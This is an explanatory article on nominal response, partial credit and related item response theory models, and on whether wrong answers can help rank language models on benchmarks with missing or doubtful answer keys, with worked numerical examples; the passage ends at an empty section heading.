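# Nominal response and partial credit models for scoring AI answers without a gold label

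## What does binary accuracy discard, and when is there no gold label to compute it from?

Nominal response models and partial credit models are statistical models from psychometrics, the study of measuring abilities and other mental traits with tests. They estimate a test-taker's ability from more than the number of right answers. The nominal response model, published by R. Darrell Bock in 1972, uses which option the test-taker chose. Geoff Masters's partial credit model, published in 1982, uses degrees of success. Both were developed for human examinees, and in 2026 researchers began to fit the nominal response model to language models. This is attractive partly because marking an answer requires a verified correct answer, and nobody has one for many of the hardest questions people now ask AI systems. If wrong answers carry information about ability, it might be possible to score a group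 of AI models from their answers alone.

### One question, four models

A four-option question might ask which body in the solar system has the most mass: (A) the Moon, (B) Saturn, (C) the Sun or (D) the Earth. Psychometricians call the question together with its options an item. The key is the option that the answer sheet records as correct, here C, and the other three options are distractors. A gold label is a correct answer that somebody has verified. Answer sheets contain mistakes, so an item can have a key but no gold label. This example is based on an item in *Every Wrong Answer Counts* (Fei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which also has the Sun as the key and Saturn as a plausible distractor. The paper takes its item from ARC-Challenge, a benchmark (a standard set of test questions) in school science.

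Suppose models P and Q choose the Sun, R chooses Saturn and S chooses the Moon. Binary scoring gives P and Q a 1 and R and S a 0, so it discards the difference between the two wrong answers. Saturn looks like the better mistake, because a test-taker who picks it may know that Saturn is a giant planet and have forgotten that the Sun counts as a body in the solar system. Choosing the Moon is hard to explain by anything except ignorance or a slip.

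Binary accuracy is the mean of these ones and zeros over all the items, the standard metric that Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, set out to improve on. Here are the same four invented models on five items, with a cross at each error:

| Item | Key | P | Q | R | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C | C | C | B ✗ | A ✗ |
| 2 | A | A | A | D ✗ | B ✗ |
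| 3 | D | D | D | D | D |
| 4 | B | A ✗ | C ✗ | B | B |
| 5 | A | D ✗ | B ✗ | A | A |

Every model scores 60%. P and R miss different items, while P and Q miss the same items but choose different distractors. Accuracy therefore discards both which items a model missed and which distractor it chose on each, and a method can recover one without the other.

Real models differ in this way too. In *Benchmark Illusion*, Yang and Wang (2026) counted how often pairs of language models gave different answers to the same item. On MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of about 12,000 multiple-choice questions in 14 disciplines, pairs with comparable accuracy disagreed on 16% to 66% of items. Among models with accuracy above 60%, the range was 16% to 38%. (Two models at exactly 60% could disagree on at most 80% of items, as P and R do, because at least one must be wrong wherever they differ.) The prompts were fixed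 and each model always gave its most probable answer, so Yang and Wang interpreted the disagreement as systematic. Their design rules out luck in sampling, but it doesn't show how many answers would change if someone reworded the prompt or shuffled the options. Their count also mixes the two losses, since it includes both items where one model is right and items where both are wrong in different ways.

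The pattern of errors can matter more than their number. Yang and Wang simulated a drug trial in which an AI annotator reads health records and marks who had an adverse reaction. The drug's true effect was a regression coefficient of 1.0. An annotator with 85% accuracy and random errors led to an estimate of 0.62. Two annotators with about 94% accuracy, whose errors fell mostly in one arm of the trial, led to estimates of 0.37 and 1.43, so choosing an annotator by accuracy would have given a worse estimate.

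### Ability and the two-parameter logistic model

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, compare a lone benchmark score to an exam average that comes without any evidence about the questions. Item response theory (IRT) is the standard way to put the questions back in. It assumes that each test-taker has a hidden trait, the ability θ, and that each item has a curve giving the probability of a correct answer at every level of θ. The usual curve for answers marked right or wrong is the two-parameter logistic model (2PL):

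$$P_i(\theta) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a_i(\theta - b_i)}}$$

The difficulty $b_i$ is the ability at which a test-taker has a 50% chance of succeeding on item $i$. The discrimination $a_i$ sets how steeply that chance rises with ability around that point. With $b = 0$ and $a = 2$, a test-taker at θ = −1 succeeds 12% of the time and one at θ = 1 succeeds 88%. With $a = 0.5$, the same two succeed 38% and 62% of the time, so the item barely separates them. If every $a_i$ equals 1, the formula becomes the Rasch model, which is older and simpler. Penfield (2014) builds up the whole family of models from it in *An NCME Instructional Module on Polytomous Item Response Theory Models*.

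To estimate ability, write $u_i = 1$ for a right answer and $u_i = 0$ for a wrong one. The likelihood of a whole row of answers is the product of the probabilities of each:

$$L(\theta) = \prod_i P_i(\theta)^{u_i}\,\bigl(1 - P_i(\theta)\bigr)^{1-u_i}$$

The estimate is the θ that maximizes this product. Setting the derivative of its logarithm to zero gives $\sum_i a_i u_i = \sum_i a_i P_i(\theta)$, so the estimate depends on the answers only through the summed discriminations of the items answered correctly. Suppose the five items in the table all have difficulty 0 and have discriminations of 0.5, 0.5, 1, 2 and 2. P and R have the same accuracy, with three items right each. P got the first three right, so its sum is 2 out of a possible 6 and its estimate is about θ = −0.4, while R got the last three right, so its sum is 5 and its estimate is about θ = 1.1.

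When all the models answer the same items, the 2PL gives equal credit for an easy item and a hard one if their discriminations are equal. Difficulty affects the comparison when models answer different items, as they do in the adaptive tests that Hofmann and colleagues propose. Their remark that a right answer to an easy item affects the estimate differently from a right answer to a difficult one therefore needs qualifying.

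The 2PL gives Q the same estimate as P, and S the same estimate as R. It uses information about which items a model missed but not which distractor the model chose, because every distractor is scored 0 before the estimate is calculated. The nominal response model instead gives each option its own curve.

Analysts estimate the item parameters by fitting the model to the answers of many test-takers at once. Hofmann and colleagues used 102 language models per benchmark. In an early use of the method in language processing, *Building an Evaluation Scale using Item Response Theory*, Lalor, Wu and Yu (2016) collected answers from nearly a thousand people for each item. The scale has no natural zero or unit. Adding a constant to every ability and every difficulty, for example, changes no probability. Analysts therefore usually set the average ability to 0 and the standard deviation to 1. An ability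 of 1.2 then means 1.2 standard deviations above that group's average on whatever the items measure. Researchers still have to show that the items measure the skill the benchmark is named after.

Multiplying the probabilities requires local independence, which means that once a test-taker's ability is known, its answer to one item gives no further information about its answer to another. Two questions about the same passage can violate this assumption, as can near-copies of one question. The product then counts one piece of evidence twice, and the estimate looks more certain than it is. Lalor and colleagues list a separate assumption that different test-takers answer independently. This is more plausible for strangers taking an exam than for language models that learned from much the same text.

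Fisher information measures how precisely a response locates ability. In the 2PL, an item's information is its squared discrimination times the probability of a right answer times the probability of a wrong one, and it peaks where ability equals difficulty. When ability is far above or below difficulty, success or failure is nearly certain, so the response adds little information. Information adds up over items, and the standard error of the ability estimate is roughly one divided by the square root of the sum. For P and R the standard errors are about 0.7 and 1.0, which are too large to establish from five items that R is the abler model.

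The same quantity can measure how much is gained by recording which distractor was chosen. Fei and colleagues, following earlier psychometric work, split the information in a chosen option into a part that right-or-wrong marking keeps and a part that comes from which distractor it was. The second part is never negative, and it is zero when the distractors' appeal relative to one another is the same at every level of ability. For example, if the models that choose Saturn are just as able as those that choose the Moon, knowing which of the two a model chose adds no information about its ability.

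### Three ways to lack a gold label

Every 2PL calculation starts from $u_i$, and computing $u_i$ requires a correct answer. People say they have no gold label in at least three situations, and they want different things in each.

Sometimes a correct answer exists but nobody has verified it. Nie, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *UQ*, collected questions from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, that had gone unanswered for at least two years. They kept 500 of about three million. Filters based on view and vote counts removed most of the others before language models judged whether each remaining question was well defined, solvable in principle and objective. Human reviewers made the final selection. The evaluator's first aim here is to get the answer, because a real person asked the question in order to know. UQ also credits models with the questions they solve, so it is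 meant to rank them as well. A method could rank ten models correctly without establishing which of their ten answers to a given question is correct.

Nie and colleagues screen candidate answers with "oracle-free validators", language models that check answers without a reference answer. The validators filter out false answers, and people verify those that remain. To measure how often the validators were right, however, Nie and colleagues needed questions with known answers. They took them from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of 2,500 very hard questions by domain experts.

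In the second situation, a key exists but there is reason to doubt it, as turned out to be true of those known answers. For *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) had experts review the whole benchmark. The experts passed 668 items as released, corrected 1,143 and left 689 undecided. The corrections were to the question, the answer or the worked solution, so 1,143 is not the number of wrong keys. Eight language models scored 7 to 10 percentage points higher on average on the revised benchmark, and 30 to 40 points higher on the items where the original question or answer had been wrong. Experts made the final decisions, but repeated attempts by language models helped guide the review, so part of the gain may come from looking hardest where the models disagreed with the key. Some of the verdicts that Nie and colleagues counted as a validator's mistakes may reflect mistakes in the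 key.

*Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land and Bikel, 2026) describes how errors in answer keys persist because benchmark makers freeze their labels at release and later makers copy them into new benchmarks. An evaluator who doubts some of the keys mostly wants a ranking that the bad items don't distort, while the benchmark's maintainer also wants the corrected answers. Both are far better off than the reader of an unsolved question, because if most keys are right, those keys can be used to identify strong models, whose answers can then help flag suspect keys among the rest. Land and Bikel build on this by checking, for each item, whether stronger models match the key more or less often than weaker ones.

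In the third situation the question has no single correct answer, so checking cannot produce a gold label. Land and Bikel found benchmark items with duplicate options, items whose answer depends on a convention, and pairs of responses too close to call. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) describes two accounts of why annotators disagree. In the first, each item has a single true label, and an annotator who departs from it has made an error because of the item's difficulty, a standing bias or a momentary lapse. In the second, which suits tasks such as judging hate speech, the true label may differ between annotators, so two people who disagree may both have labelled correctly.

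Disagreement alone doesn't show which account fits. Lalor and colleagues took 180 sentence pairs on which at least four of five annotators had agreed about whether one sentence follows from the other, and asked nearly a thousand people about each. For 28% of the pairs, no label reached a two-thirds majority. Some of those people were surely careless, despite attention checks, and some of the sentences were surely ambiguous. For such questions, an evaluator can't expect a single correct answer and can only rank models by how far their responses fall short of the defensible ones.

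One benchmark can contain all three situations. The 689 undecided items in HLE-Verified include some that needed a specialist who wasn't available and others on which the experts still disagreed.

### Whether errors are informative, and whether anyone can use them

Wrong answers may carry information about ability beyond the fact that they are wrong. A researcher with good answer keys can find out by separating the right answers from the wrong ones and checking whether abler models choose different distractors than weaker models do. But this test requires a key, so even a very clear positive result would not show whether the information can be used on unsolved questions, where the researcher can't tell which answers are wrong.

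Without the key column in the table above, the correct options could be estimated by vote. The most popular option is correct on all five items because the wrong answers scatter. On item 4, P chose A, Q chose C, and R and S chose the correct option, B. If Q had also chosen A, the vote would have been tied. If S had chosen A too, A would have won by three to one, and R, the only model with the right answer, would have been marked wrong. Whether a statistical model fitted only to the chosen options can do better than a vote depends on identifiability, which means that different accounts of which AI models are able and which options are correct always predict different data.

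## How does the nominal response model read ability from the option chosen?

In the nominal response model (NRM), which Bock proposed in *Estimating item parameters and latent ability when responses are scored* (1972), a test-taker of ability θ chooses option $k$ with probability

$$P_k(\theta) = \frac{e^{a_k\theta + c_k}}{\sum_{h=1}^{m} e^{a_h\theta + c_h}}$$

where $m$ is the number of options, $a_k$ is the slope of option $k$ and $c_k$ is its intercept. The exponential turns $a_k\theta + c_k$ into a positive number, and dividing by the sum makes the probabilities add up to 1. This is multinomial logistic regression, as *HITSnDIFFs* (2024), a paper on inferring people's abilities from their answers, points out. In ordinary regression, though, the analyst observes the predictor, and here the predictor θ is hidden. With two options the NRM reduces to the 2PL, whose discrimination is then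 the difference between the two slopes.

The formula does not specify which option is correct, so the model might interest someone without a gold label. For the same reason, a fit can come out reversed, with the correct answers at the low end of the scale.

### Slopes, intercepts and option curves

Dividing the probability of one option by that of another gives the odds between them:

$$\frac{P_k(\theta)}{P_h(\theta)} = e^{(a_k - a_h)\theta + (c_k - c_h)}$$

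Only differences between slopes matter, so analysts usually make the slopes of an item sum to zero, and the intercepts likewise. Take the question about the most massive body in the solar system, and suppose that the Sun (the correct answer) has a slope of 1, Saturn 0.4, the Earth −0.4 and the Moon −1, all with intercepts of zero. These numbers are invented. Each extra unit of ability then multiplies the odds of choosing the Sun over Saturn by $e^{0.6}$, about 1.8, and the odds of choosing the Sun over the Moon by $e^{2}$, about 7.4. The probabilities at four levels of ability are:

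| Option | Slope | θ = −2 | θ = 0 | θ = 2 | θ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun (correct) | 1 | 1.3% | 25% | 72% | 91% |
| Saturn | 0.4 | 4% | 25% | 22% | 8% |
| Earth | −0.4 | 22% | 25% | 4% | 0.3% |
| Moon | −1 | 72% | 25% | 1.3% | 0.03% |

As θ increases, the Sun's curve always rises and the Moon's always falls. Saturn's peaks at about 29% near θ = 0.7, and the Earth's peaks at the same height near θ = −0.7. Samejima (1979) notes in *A New Family of Models for the Multiple-Choice Item* that if the slopes differ, the curve for the option with the highest slope always rises, the curve for the one with the lowest always falls, and the others peak in the order of their slopes. This happens because $P_k$ changes with θ at the rate $P_k(a_k - \bar a)$, where $\bar a(\theta) = \sum_h a_h P_h(\theta)$ is the average slope of the options that test-takers at θ choose. An option's curve rises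 while its slope is above that average. The average increases with ability and eventually exceeds every slope except the highest.

A positive slope on a distractor therefore means that the strongest test-takers choose it more readily than options with lower slopes, though they may still choose another option more often. In the table, 4% of test-takers choose Saturn at θ = −2 and 22% choose it at θ = 2, so someone who picks it is probably fairly able, though probably less able than someone who picks the Sun.

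The intercepts set how popular the options are at θ = 0, and together with the slopes they make two options' curves cross at $\theta = -(c_k - c_h)/(a_k - a_h)$. Penfield gives an example in which the correct option is the reference, with slope and intercept both 0. Three distractors have slopes of −1.5, −2 and −1.5 and intercepts of 0, 0 and −1. The distractor with slope −2 is the most popular option among very weak test-takers. The two with slopes of −1.5 differ only in their intercepts, so test-takers at every level of ability choose the one with intercept 0 $e^1$, or about 2.7, times as often as the other, and knowing which of the two somebody chose gives no information about ability.

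If the model holds, test-takers who choose options with higher slopes have higher average ability. This follows from the odds formula, in which the odds of choosing an option over one with a lower slope increase steadily with ability. For models that need the options ranked in advance, Samejima suggests a rough way to get the same order by hand. Her method needs an answer key, because the analyst first marks the test right or wrong, then estimates each test-taker's ability from the marks and compares the average ability of those who chose each option.

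*Quantitatively ranking incorrect responses to multiple-choice questions using item response theory* (2019) uses these slopes to rank wrong answers on a test of Newtonian mechanics, treating a wrong answer with a higher slope as a better one. "Better" here means only that abler students choose it. They may choose it because it reflects partial understanding or because they all fell for the same trick in the wording. The slope doesn't show which explanation is right, but a physicist can often tell by reading the option.

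### Where the formula comes from

Samejima reconstructs the assumptions behind the model. Each option exerts a pull on the test-taker that follows a normal distribution, with an average that changes linearly with ability θ and a constant spread. At a given ability, the pulls of different options are independent. Given only two options, the test-taker chooses the one with the stronger pull, so the probability of preferring the Sun to Saturn depends on the difference between two normal variables. The logistic curve closely approximates the normal one, and substituting it makes the odds the exponential of a linear function of θ. To extend this from pairs to a whole item, the model also assumes that the odds between two options don't depend on which other options are offered.

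That last assumption may not hold. If a test-maker replaced the Moon with Jupiter, the new option would probably take more choices from Saturn than from the Sun, because anyone thinking of giant planets would now have two to pick from. This would change the odds between the Sun and Saturn. Slopes and intercepts therefore describe one set of options, and analysts should re-estimate them after a distractor changes.

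*Sequential Design for Computerized Adaptive Testing that Allows for Response Revision* (Wang, Fellouris and Chang, 2015) uses this assumption in a test that lets examinees change their answers. The probability of a new answer is its NRM probability divided by the total NRM probability of the options the examinee has not yet tried. A test-taker at θ = 0 who changes their answer from the Moon would then choose each of the other three options with a probability of one third. The design needs no extra item parameters, and it gives some credit to an examinee who moves from a bad distractor to a better option.

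### From chosen options to an ability estimate

Suppose that the slopes and intercepts are known. The likelihood is again a product, now of the probabilities of the chosen options, and for a single item its logarithm is

$$\log P_k(\theta) = a_k\theta + c_k - \log \sum_h e^{a_h\theta + c_h}$$

and its derivative with respect to θ is $a_k - \bar a(\theta)$, the slope of the chosen option minus the average slope at that ability. Adding up the items and setting the total to zero gives

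$$\sum_i a_{i,x_i} = \sum_i \bar a_i(\theta)$$

where $x_i$ is the option chosen on item $i$. The left side is the sum of the slopes of the chosen options, and the right side is the sum that the model predicts for a test-taker of ability θ. The estimate is the ability at which they agree.

Each option's slope is therefore its credit. The 2PL scores every wrong answer as 0, but the NRM can give a wrong answer slightly less credit than the right one or much less. Intercepts don't appear on the left side and affect the estimate only through the predicted sum, so two test-takers who answer the same items get equal estimates if the slopes of their chosen options have equal sums.

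The 2PL could not separate the invented models P and Q because they got the same three items right and the same two wrong. Suppose all five items have the slopes and intercepts of the Sun item, and that P's two wrong options each have a slope of 0.4 and Q's each have a slope of −1. The slopes of the chosen options then sum to 3 + 0.8 = 3.8 for P and 3 − 2 = 1 for Q. The predicted sum reaches 3.8 at about θ = 1.9 and 1 at about θ = 0.35, whereas right-or-wrong marking with the same curves would put both models at about θ = 1.3. The estimates now differ, but their standard errors are about 1.0 for P and 0.6 for Q, so five items are again too few to show that P is abler.

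A model with fewer right answers can also score higher than one with more. Two right answers and three errors with a slope of 0.4 each sum to 3.2, well above Q's 1, although the accuracy is 40% against Q's 60%. Whether that is a fault depends on what the test is for. Tomkowicz and Rogers (2005), in *The Use of One-, Two-, and Three-Parameter and Nominal Item Response Scoring*, write that right-or-wrong marking may be warranted if partial knowledge is irrelevant to the ability being measured, but a score that uses the wrong answers may be more valid if it is relevant.

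The likelihood equation has no solution for some rows of answers. Wang and colleagues point out that if every chosen option has the highest slope on its item, the sum on the left is at its maximum, and the predicted sum approaches it only as θ goes to infinity. If every chosen option has the lowest slope, the sum is at its minimum, and the predicted sum approaches it only as θ goes to negative infinity. When the correct option has the highest slope on every item, as it should, a test-taker with a perfect score has no finite ability estimate. The usual remedy is to assume in advance that abilities follow a normal distribution, which adds a term that pulls each estimate toward the average. Tomkowicz and Rogers used estimates of this kind because they exist for every pattern of answers, including all right and all wrong.

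Ability estimates at the top of the scale need careful reading because models with perfect scores on the same test all get the same estimate, and its size depends on the assumed distribution of ability and the length of the test. With a standard normal distribution and items like the Sun item, a perfect score gives an estimate of about 1.6 on five items and about 2.7 on 20.

### How much the distractors add

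Fisher information is the variance of the derivative of the log-likelihood. For one item that derivative is $a_k - \bar a(\theta)$, and its mean is zero, so

$$I(\theta) = \sum_k P_k(\theta)\,\bigl(a_k - \bar a(\theta)\bigr)^2$$

An item's information is thus the variance of its options' slopes, with each option weighted by the probability that the test-taker chooses it. Information is large when test-takers of the same ability spread their choices over options with very different slopes. Wang and colleagues note that it shrinks to zero at both ends of the ability scale, as it does in the 2PL.

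Right-or-wrong marking keeps only part of this. Let $P$ be the probability of the correct option, $a_c$ its slope and $\bar a_w$ the average slope of the distractors, weighted by their popularity at θ. The variance of a whole population is the variance between its groups plus the average variance within them. Taking the right answers as one group and the wrong answers as the other gives

$$I(\theta) = P(1-P)(a_c - \bar a_w)^2 + (1-P)\,\mathrm{Var}_w(a)$$

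where $\mathrm{Var}_w(a)$ is the variance of the slopes among the distractors. The term with $(a_c - \bar a_w)^2$ is exactly the information in the right-or-wrong mark. It has the same form as in the 2PL, with $a_c - \bar a_w$ as the discrimination. The rest is what the choice of distractor adds, so this is the split that Fei and colleagues use, written in terms of slopes. The total can be computed without knowing which option is correct, but dividing it up takes a key.

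The distractor part is zero when all the distractors have the same slope, even if some are chosen far more often than others. It is also small whenever $1-P$ is small, because a test-taker who makes few errors reveals little through the choice of distractor.

At θ = 0 each option of the Sun item has a probability of one quarter. The slopes average zero, so the total information is (1 + 0.16 + 0.16 + 1)/4 = 0.58. The distractors' slopes average −1/3, so the right-or-wrong part is 0.25 × 0.75 × (4/3)² = 0.333. The variance among the distractors is 0.329, and multiplying it by 0.75 gives the remaining 0.247. Recording the distractor therefore adds 74% to the information. The last two columns of this table give the number of such items needed to bring the standard error down to 0.3:

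| θ | Answers right | Total information | Right-or-wrong part | Distractor part | Gain | Items, marked right or wrong | Items, by option chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 1.3% | 0.170 | 0.043 | 0.127 | about 300% | 261 | 66 |
| 0 | 25% | 0.580 | 0.333 | 0.247 | 74% | 34 | 20 |
| 2 | 72% | 0.170 | 0.126 | 0.044 | 35% | 88 | 66 |
| 4 | 91% | 0.035 | 0.032 | 0.003 | 8% | 348 | 321 |

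The slopes are symmetric around zero, so the total information is the same at θ = −2 as at θ = 2, but it is split very differently between the right/wrong mark and the choice of wrong answer. At θ = −2 nearly all answers are wrong, so the marks hardly distinguish a weak test-taker from a very weak one, but the wrong answers they chose do. At θ = 2 most of the information is in the mark.

There is a second reason for the decline at the top. When strong test-takers do err, they nearly all make the same error. At θ = 4, Saturn accounts for 96% of the wrong answers, so learning that a model chose it is hardly news. Saturn's slope is also the closest to the Sun's, which makes the right-or-wrong mark itself less telling. The discrimination $a_c - \bar a_w$ is 1.8 at θ = −2, 1.3 at θ = 0 and only 0.6 at θ = 4. (In the 2PL it would be constant. An item that follows the NRM therefore generally stops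 following the 2PL exactly once somebody merges its distractors into a single "wrong" category.)

The 300% figure depends on an assumption of the NRM that may well be false. The model assumes that very weak test-takers converge on the option with the lowest slope, here the Moon, so their chance of choosing the correct answer falls toward zero. Penfield calls this a drawback for multiple-choice items, since someone who knows nothing can still guess. Samejima found it unrealistic for a wrong answer to keep getting more popular as ability falls, and thought the NRM suitable only where examiners strongly discourage guessing. Her own model adds a hidden "no idea" category whose members choose each option with equal probability.

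Guessing of this sort would greatly reduce the information at the bottom of the scale. Suppose that half of all answers around θ = −2 were random guesses and the other half followed the NRM. The total information in the Sun item would fall from 0.170 to 0.026. The right-or-wrong part would fall even further, to about 0.001, so recording the distractor would increase the information by about 2,000%. Even so, it would take more than 400 such items to reach a standard error of 0.3. A percentage gain over right-or-wrong marking can be huge simply because that marking gave almost no information, so it should always be reported with the absolute amount.

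### Bock's vocabulary test, and strong models on easy tests

Bock applied the model to the answers that a large sample of people gave to 20 vocabulary items. The fit was excellent by a chi-square test, which compares the predicted numbers of responses with the observed ones. He then compared the information curves for scoring the same answers by the option chosen and by right or wrong. Scoring by option was substantially more precise for people below the median ability and about equally precise for people above it.

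The table above shows this pattern, as the factor $1-P$ would lead one to expect. The information curves are calculated from a fitted model, so they give the precision that a test would have if the fitted slopes and intercepts were correct. Bock's good fit supports that assumption for his vocabulary items, but it does not test the precision directly, as a comparison with a second test of the same people would. Tomkowicz and Rogers cite later studies by several groups that also found more precise estimates from wrong answers, particularly for examinees below the average, though psychometricians have disputed how large the gain is.

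Distractors also provide little information unless some students choose them. Tomkowicz and Rogers studied school-leaving examinations in Alberta, where panels of teachers had identified items with absurd options that most students would know were wrong. Students of low ability seldom chose these options, and other students hardly ever did. Such an option may have a very low slope, which makes choosing it strong evidence of low ability, but its contribution to the information is weighted by the probability that a student chooses it, which is close to zero.

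The NRM adds least information on benchmarks that the best AI models have nearly solved, where evaluators most want a finer measure than accuracy. The variance of numbers within a range of width $r$ is at most $r^2/4$, so the distractor part of an item's information is at most $(1-P)\,r^2/4$, where $r$ is the gap between the highest and lowest distractor slopes. For the Sun item $r$ is 1.4, so this limit is 0.025 at 95% accuracy. Reaching it would require the few remaining errors to split evenly between Saturn and the Moon, but strong models that err would probably choose Saturn nearly every time.

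How much the choice of distractor adds, however, depends on ability relative to the item, not on ability alone. Subtracting four times each option's slope from its intercept moves all the curves of the Sun item four units to the right. A model at θ = 4 then answers only 25% of such items correctly, and its choice of distractor adds 74% to the information, as it did for a test-taker at θ = 0 on the original item. Strong models on very hard questions are in the same position as weak students on ordinary ones, so their errors could be worth recording, provided the distractors on those questions appeal differently to models of different ability and the models are not merely guessing.

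## What do partial credit models require that the nominal model does not?

A partial credit model needs somebody to order the responses first, from no credit to full credit, whereas the nominal response model estimates the worth of each option from the answers. Masters (1982), in *A Rasch Model for Partial Credit Scoring*, developed the partial credit model (PCM) for items with two or more ordered response levels, and the number of levels can differ between items. Tutz (2019), in *On the Structure of Ordered Latent Trait Models*, revisits one of Masters's examples, the calculation √(9.0/0.3 − 5). A student who only divides correctly reaches 30 and earns level 1. Subtracting correctly as well gives 25 and earns level 2, and then taking the square root gives 5 and earns level 3.

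### From adjacent levels to a formula

The PCM compares two neighboring levels at a time. Among responses from test-takers of ability θ that end up in level $r-1$ or level $r$, the log-odds of the higher level are

$$\log\frac{P_r(\theta)}{P_{r-1}(\theta)} = \theta - \delta_r$$

This is the Rasch model applied to two levels. The threshold $\delta_r$ is the ability at which the two are equally likely. Adding up these equations from level 1 to level $r$ gives the log-odds of level $r$ against level 0, which are $r\theta - (\delta_1 + \dots + \delta_r)$. Taking exponentials and dividing by their total, so that the probabilities add up to 1, gives the PCM:

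$$P_r(\theta) = \frac{e^{r\theta - (\delta_1 + \dots + \delta_r)}}{\sum_{s=0}^{k} e^{s\theta - (\delta_1 + \dots + \delta_s)}}$$

Here $k$ is the top level, and for level 0 the exponent is zero.

Muraki, in *A Generalized Partial Credit Model* (1992), let items differ in how sharply they separate test-takers. His generalized partial credit model (GPCM) replaces $\theta - \delta_r$ with $a(\theta - \delta_r)$, so the exponent for level $r$ becomes $ra\theta - a(\delta_1 + \dots + \delta_r)$. This is a slope times $\theta$ plus an intercept, as in the NRM, so the GPCM is an NRM whose slopes must rise in equal steps (0, $a$, $2a$, $3a$ and so on). In the PCM the step is 1 on every item. For an item with four possible responses, the NRM has six free parameters, the GPCM four and the PCM three.

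The invented item about the most massive body in the solar system had slopes of −1 for the Moon, −0.4 for the Earth, 0.4 for Saturn and 1 for the Sun. Successive slopes differ by 0.6, 0.8 and 0.6, so a GPCM with $a = 2/3$ would closely approximate these slopes, provided the analyst put the four bodies in that order. Putting Saturn at the bottom would force its curve to fall steadily as ability rises, regardless of the data.

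Penfield's example suits the GPCM less well. Its distractors have slopes of −2, −1.5 and −1.5, against 0 for the correct option. The two distractors with equal slopes can share a level, because the sum of two exponentials with the same slope is again an exponential with that slope. But the steps between the three levels are then 0.5 and 1.5. A GPCM spaces its levels equally, so it would give the shared level half of full credit instead of the quarter implied by the slopes.

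### What the total score contains

In the partial credit model, each category's slope equals its credit level, so the sum of slopes that determines an ability estimate in the nominal response model becomes the total credit. For example, on two three-level items, full credit on one and none on the other gives the same ability estimate as half credit on both.

The total of a row of responses contains all the row's information about ability, θ. The probability of a row is $e^{\theta \times \text{total}}$, times a factor that depends on the responses but not on θ, divided by a quantity that is the same for every row. When two rows have the same total, the ratio of their probabilities is therefore the same at every ability, so knowing which one occurred adds no information about θ. In the GPCM, the same holds for a weighted total, with each item's credit multiplied by that item's $a$.

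This makes scoring simple, but it requires the strong assumption that every step of credit is worth the same. If a rubric gives one point for restating a problem and another for solving it, the PCM treats the two points alike.

### Reversed thresholds

The formula doesn't require thresholds to increase. Suppose an essay can earn Fail, Pass or Distinction, with thresholds of −1 and 1. At θ = 0 the three exponentials are 1, $e$ and 1, which add up to 4.72. With thresholds of 1 and −1 they are 1, $1/e$ and 1, which add up to 2.37. Dividing by these totals gives the probabilities below. The last two columns give the Fisher information, which in the PCM is the variance of the level.

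| Thresholds | Fail | Pass | Distinction | Information at θ = 0 | Information at θ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1, then 1 | 0.21 | 0.58 | 0.21 | 0.42 | 0.11 |
| 1, then −1 | 0.42 | 0.16 | 0.42 | 0.84 | 0.03 |

With the reversed thresholds, Pass is more likely than Fail only above θ = 1 and more likely than Distinction only below θ = −1, so it is never the most likely grade. The item is still useful because it divides test-takers sharply at θ = 0, where it gives twice as much information as it did with the thresholds in order, though it gives much less at θ = 3.

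Psychometricians disagree about whether reversed thresholds are a fault. David Andrich takes them as evidence that the categories are not working as ordered. As Tutz reports the argument, Andrich imagines two judges who work independently. One decides whether each essay meets the standard for Pass, and the other whether it meets the standard for Distinction. Distinction is meant to be the higher standard, so its threshold should be higher too. Reversed thresholds would put the borderline between Pass and Distinction at a lower ability than the borderline between Fail and Pass, which contradicts what the grades mean. Andrich considers it a strength of the PCM that it does not force the thresholds into order, because the estimates can then show that a grading scheme has failed.

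Adams, Wu and Wilson (2012), in *The Rasch Rating Model and the Disordered Threshold Controversy*, conclude that if the data fit the model, the levels are ordered whatever order the thresholds are in. This is because, in the first equation above, a rise in θ always increases the odds of the higher of two neighboring levels. Reversed thresholds reflect how many responses fall in each level. *Disordered Rasch-Andrich thresholds*, a page from Winsteps, which makes software for Rasch models, gives an example with 500 people at level 0, 10 at level 1 and 490 at level 2. The thresholds are roughly ln(500/10) = 3.9 and ln(10/490) = −3.9, although the data fit the model perfectly.

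Tutz agrees with Adams and colleagues but finds the story of the two judges incomplete, because independent judges could decide that an essay deserves a Distinction but not a Pass. The PCM results only if somebody discards those impossible verdicts, and Tutz argues that discarding them is what puts the levels in order.

Some of the confusion goes back to Masters, who first explained the thresholds as the difficulties of successive steps. Verhelst and Verstralen, in *Some Considerations on the Partial Credit Model*, reject that interpretation, and Tutz notes that Masters later described the comparison of two adjacent levels as the heart of the model. The reversed example shows how the two interpretations differ. At θ = 0, 58% of test-takers earn at least a Pass. But the first threshold concerns only those who end with Fail or Pass, and 27% of them have a Pass, because most of those who got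 past Fail went on to Distinction.

Verhelst and Verstralen show that the PCM suits sums of right-or-wrong responses that need not be independent, which offers another way to understand reversed thresholds. Suppose that a question has two parts, each following the Rasch model, and that a test-taker's level is the number of parts answered correctly. If the parts are independent at a given ability, the second threshold is always at least 2 ln 2, about 1.39, above the first. Thresholds can reverse only if success on one part makes success on the other more likely. For example, if the thresholds are 1 and −1 and the parts are equally hard, a test-taker at θ = 0 has an 84% chance of getting one part right if they get the other right, but a 16% chance if they get it wrong. Reversed thresholds therefore show that partial success on an item is rare. They don't show that partial success is worth less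 than failure or more than full success.

Ordered thresholds don't prove that the analyst chose the right order. An item with 210, 580 and 210 responses at its three levels has thresholds near −1 and 1 by the rough calculation from counts, and swapping the top and bottom levels by mistake wouldn't change them. To check the order, the analyst has to see whether abler test-takers reach the higher levels, for example by fitting an NRM and looking at the slopes.

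A common remedy for reversed thresholds is to merge a rare level with its neighbor. In the GPCM, this adds two exponentials with different slopes, so the result no longer has the model's form. Quan and Wang (2025), in *Collapsing or Not?*, simulated 12 items with five levels and merged a level that at most about 5% of test-takers reached. Merging biased the estimated item parameters, and a fit test detected the misfit only in the larger samples. Someone with answers from 150 test-takers might therefore merge levels without detecting the misfit.

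### Where the order can come from

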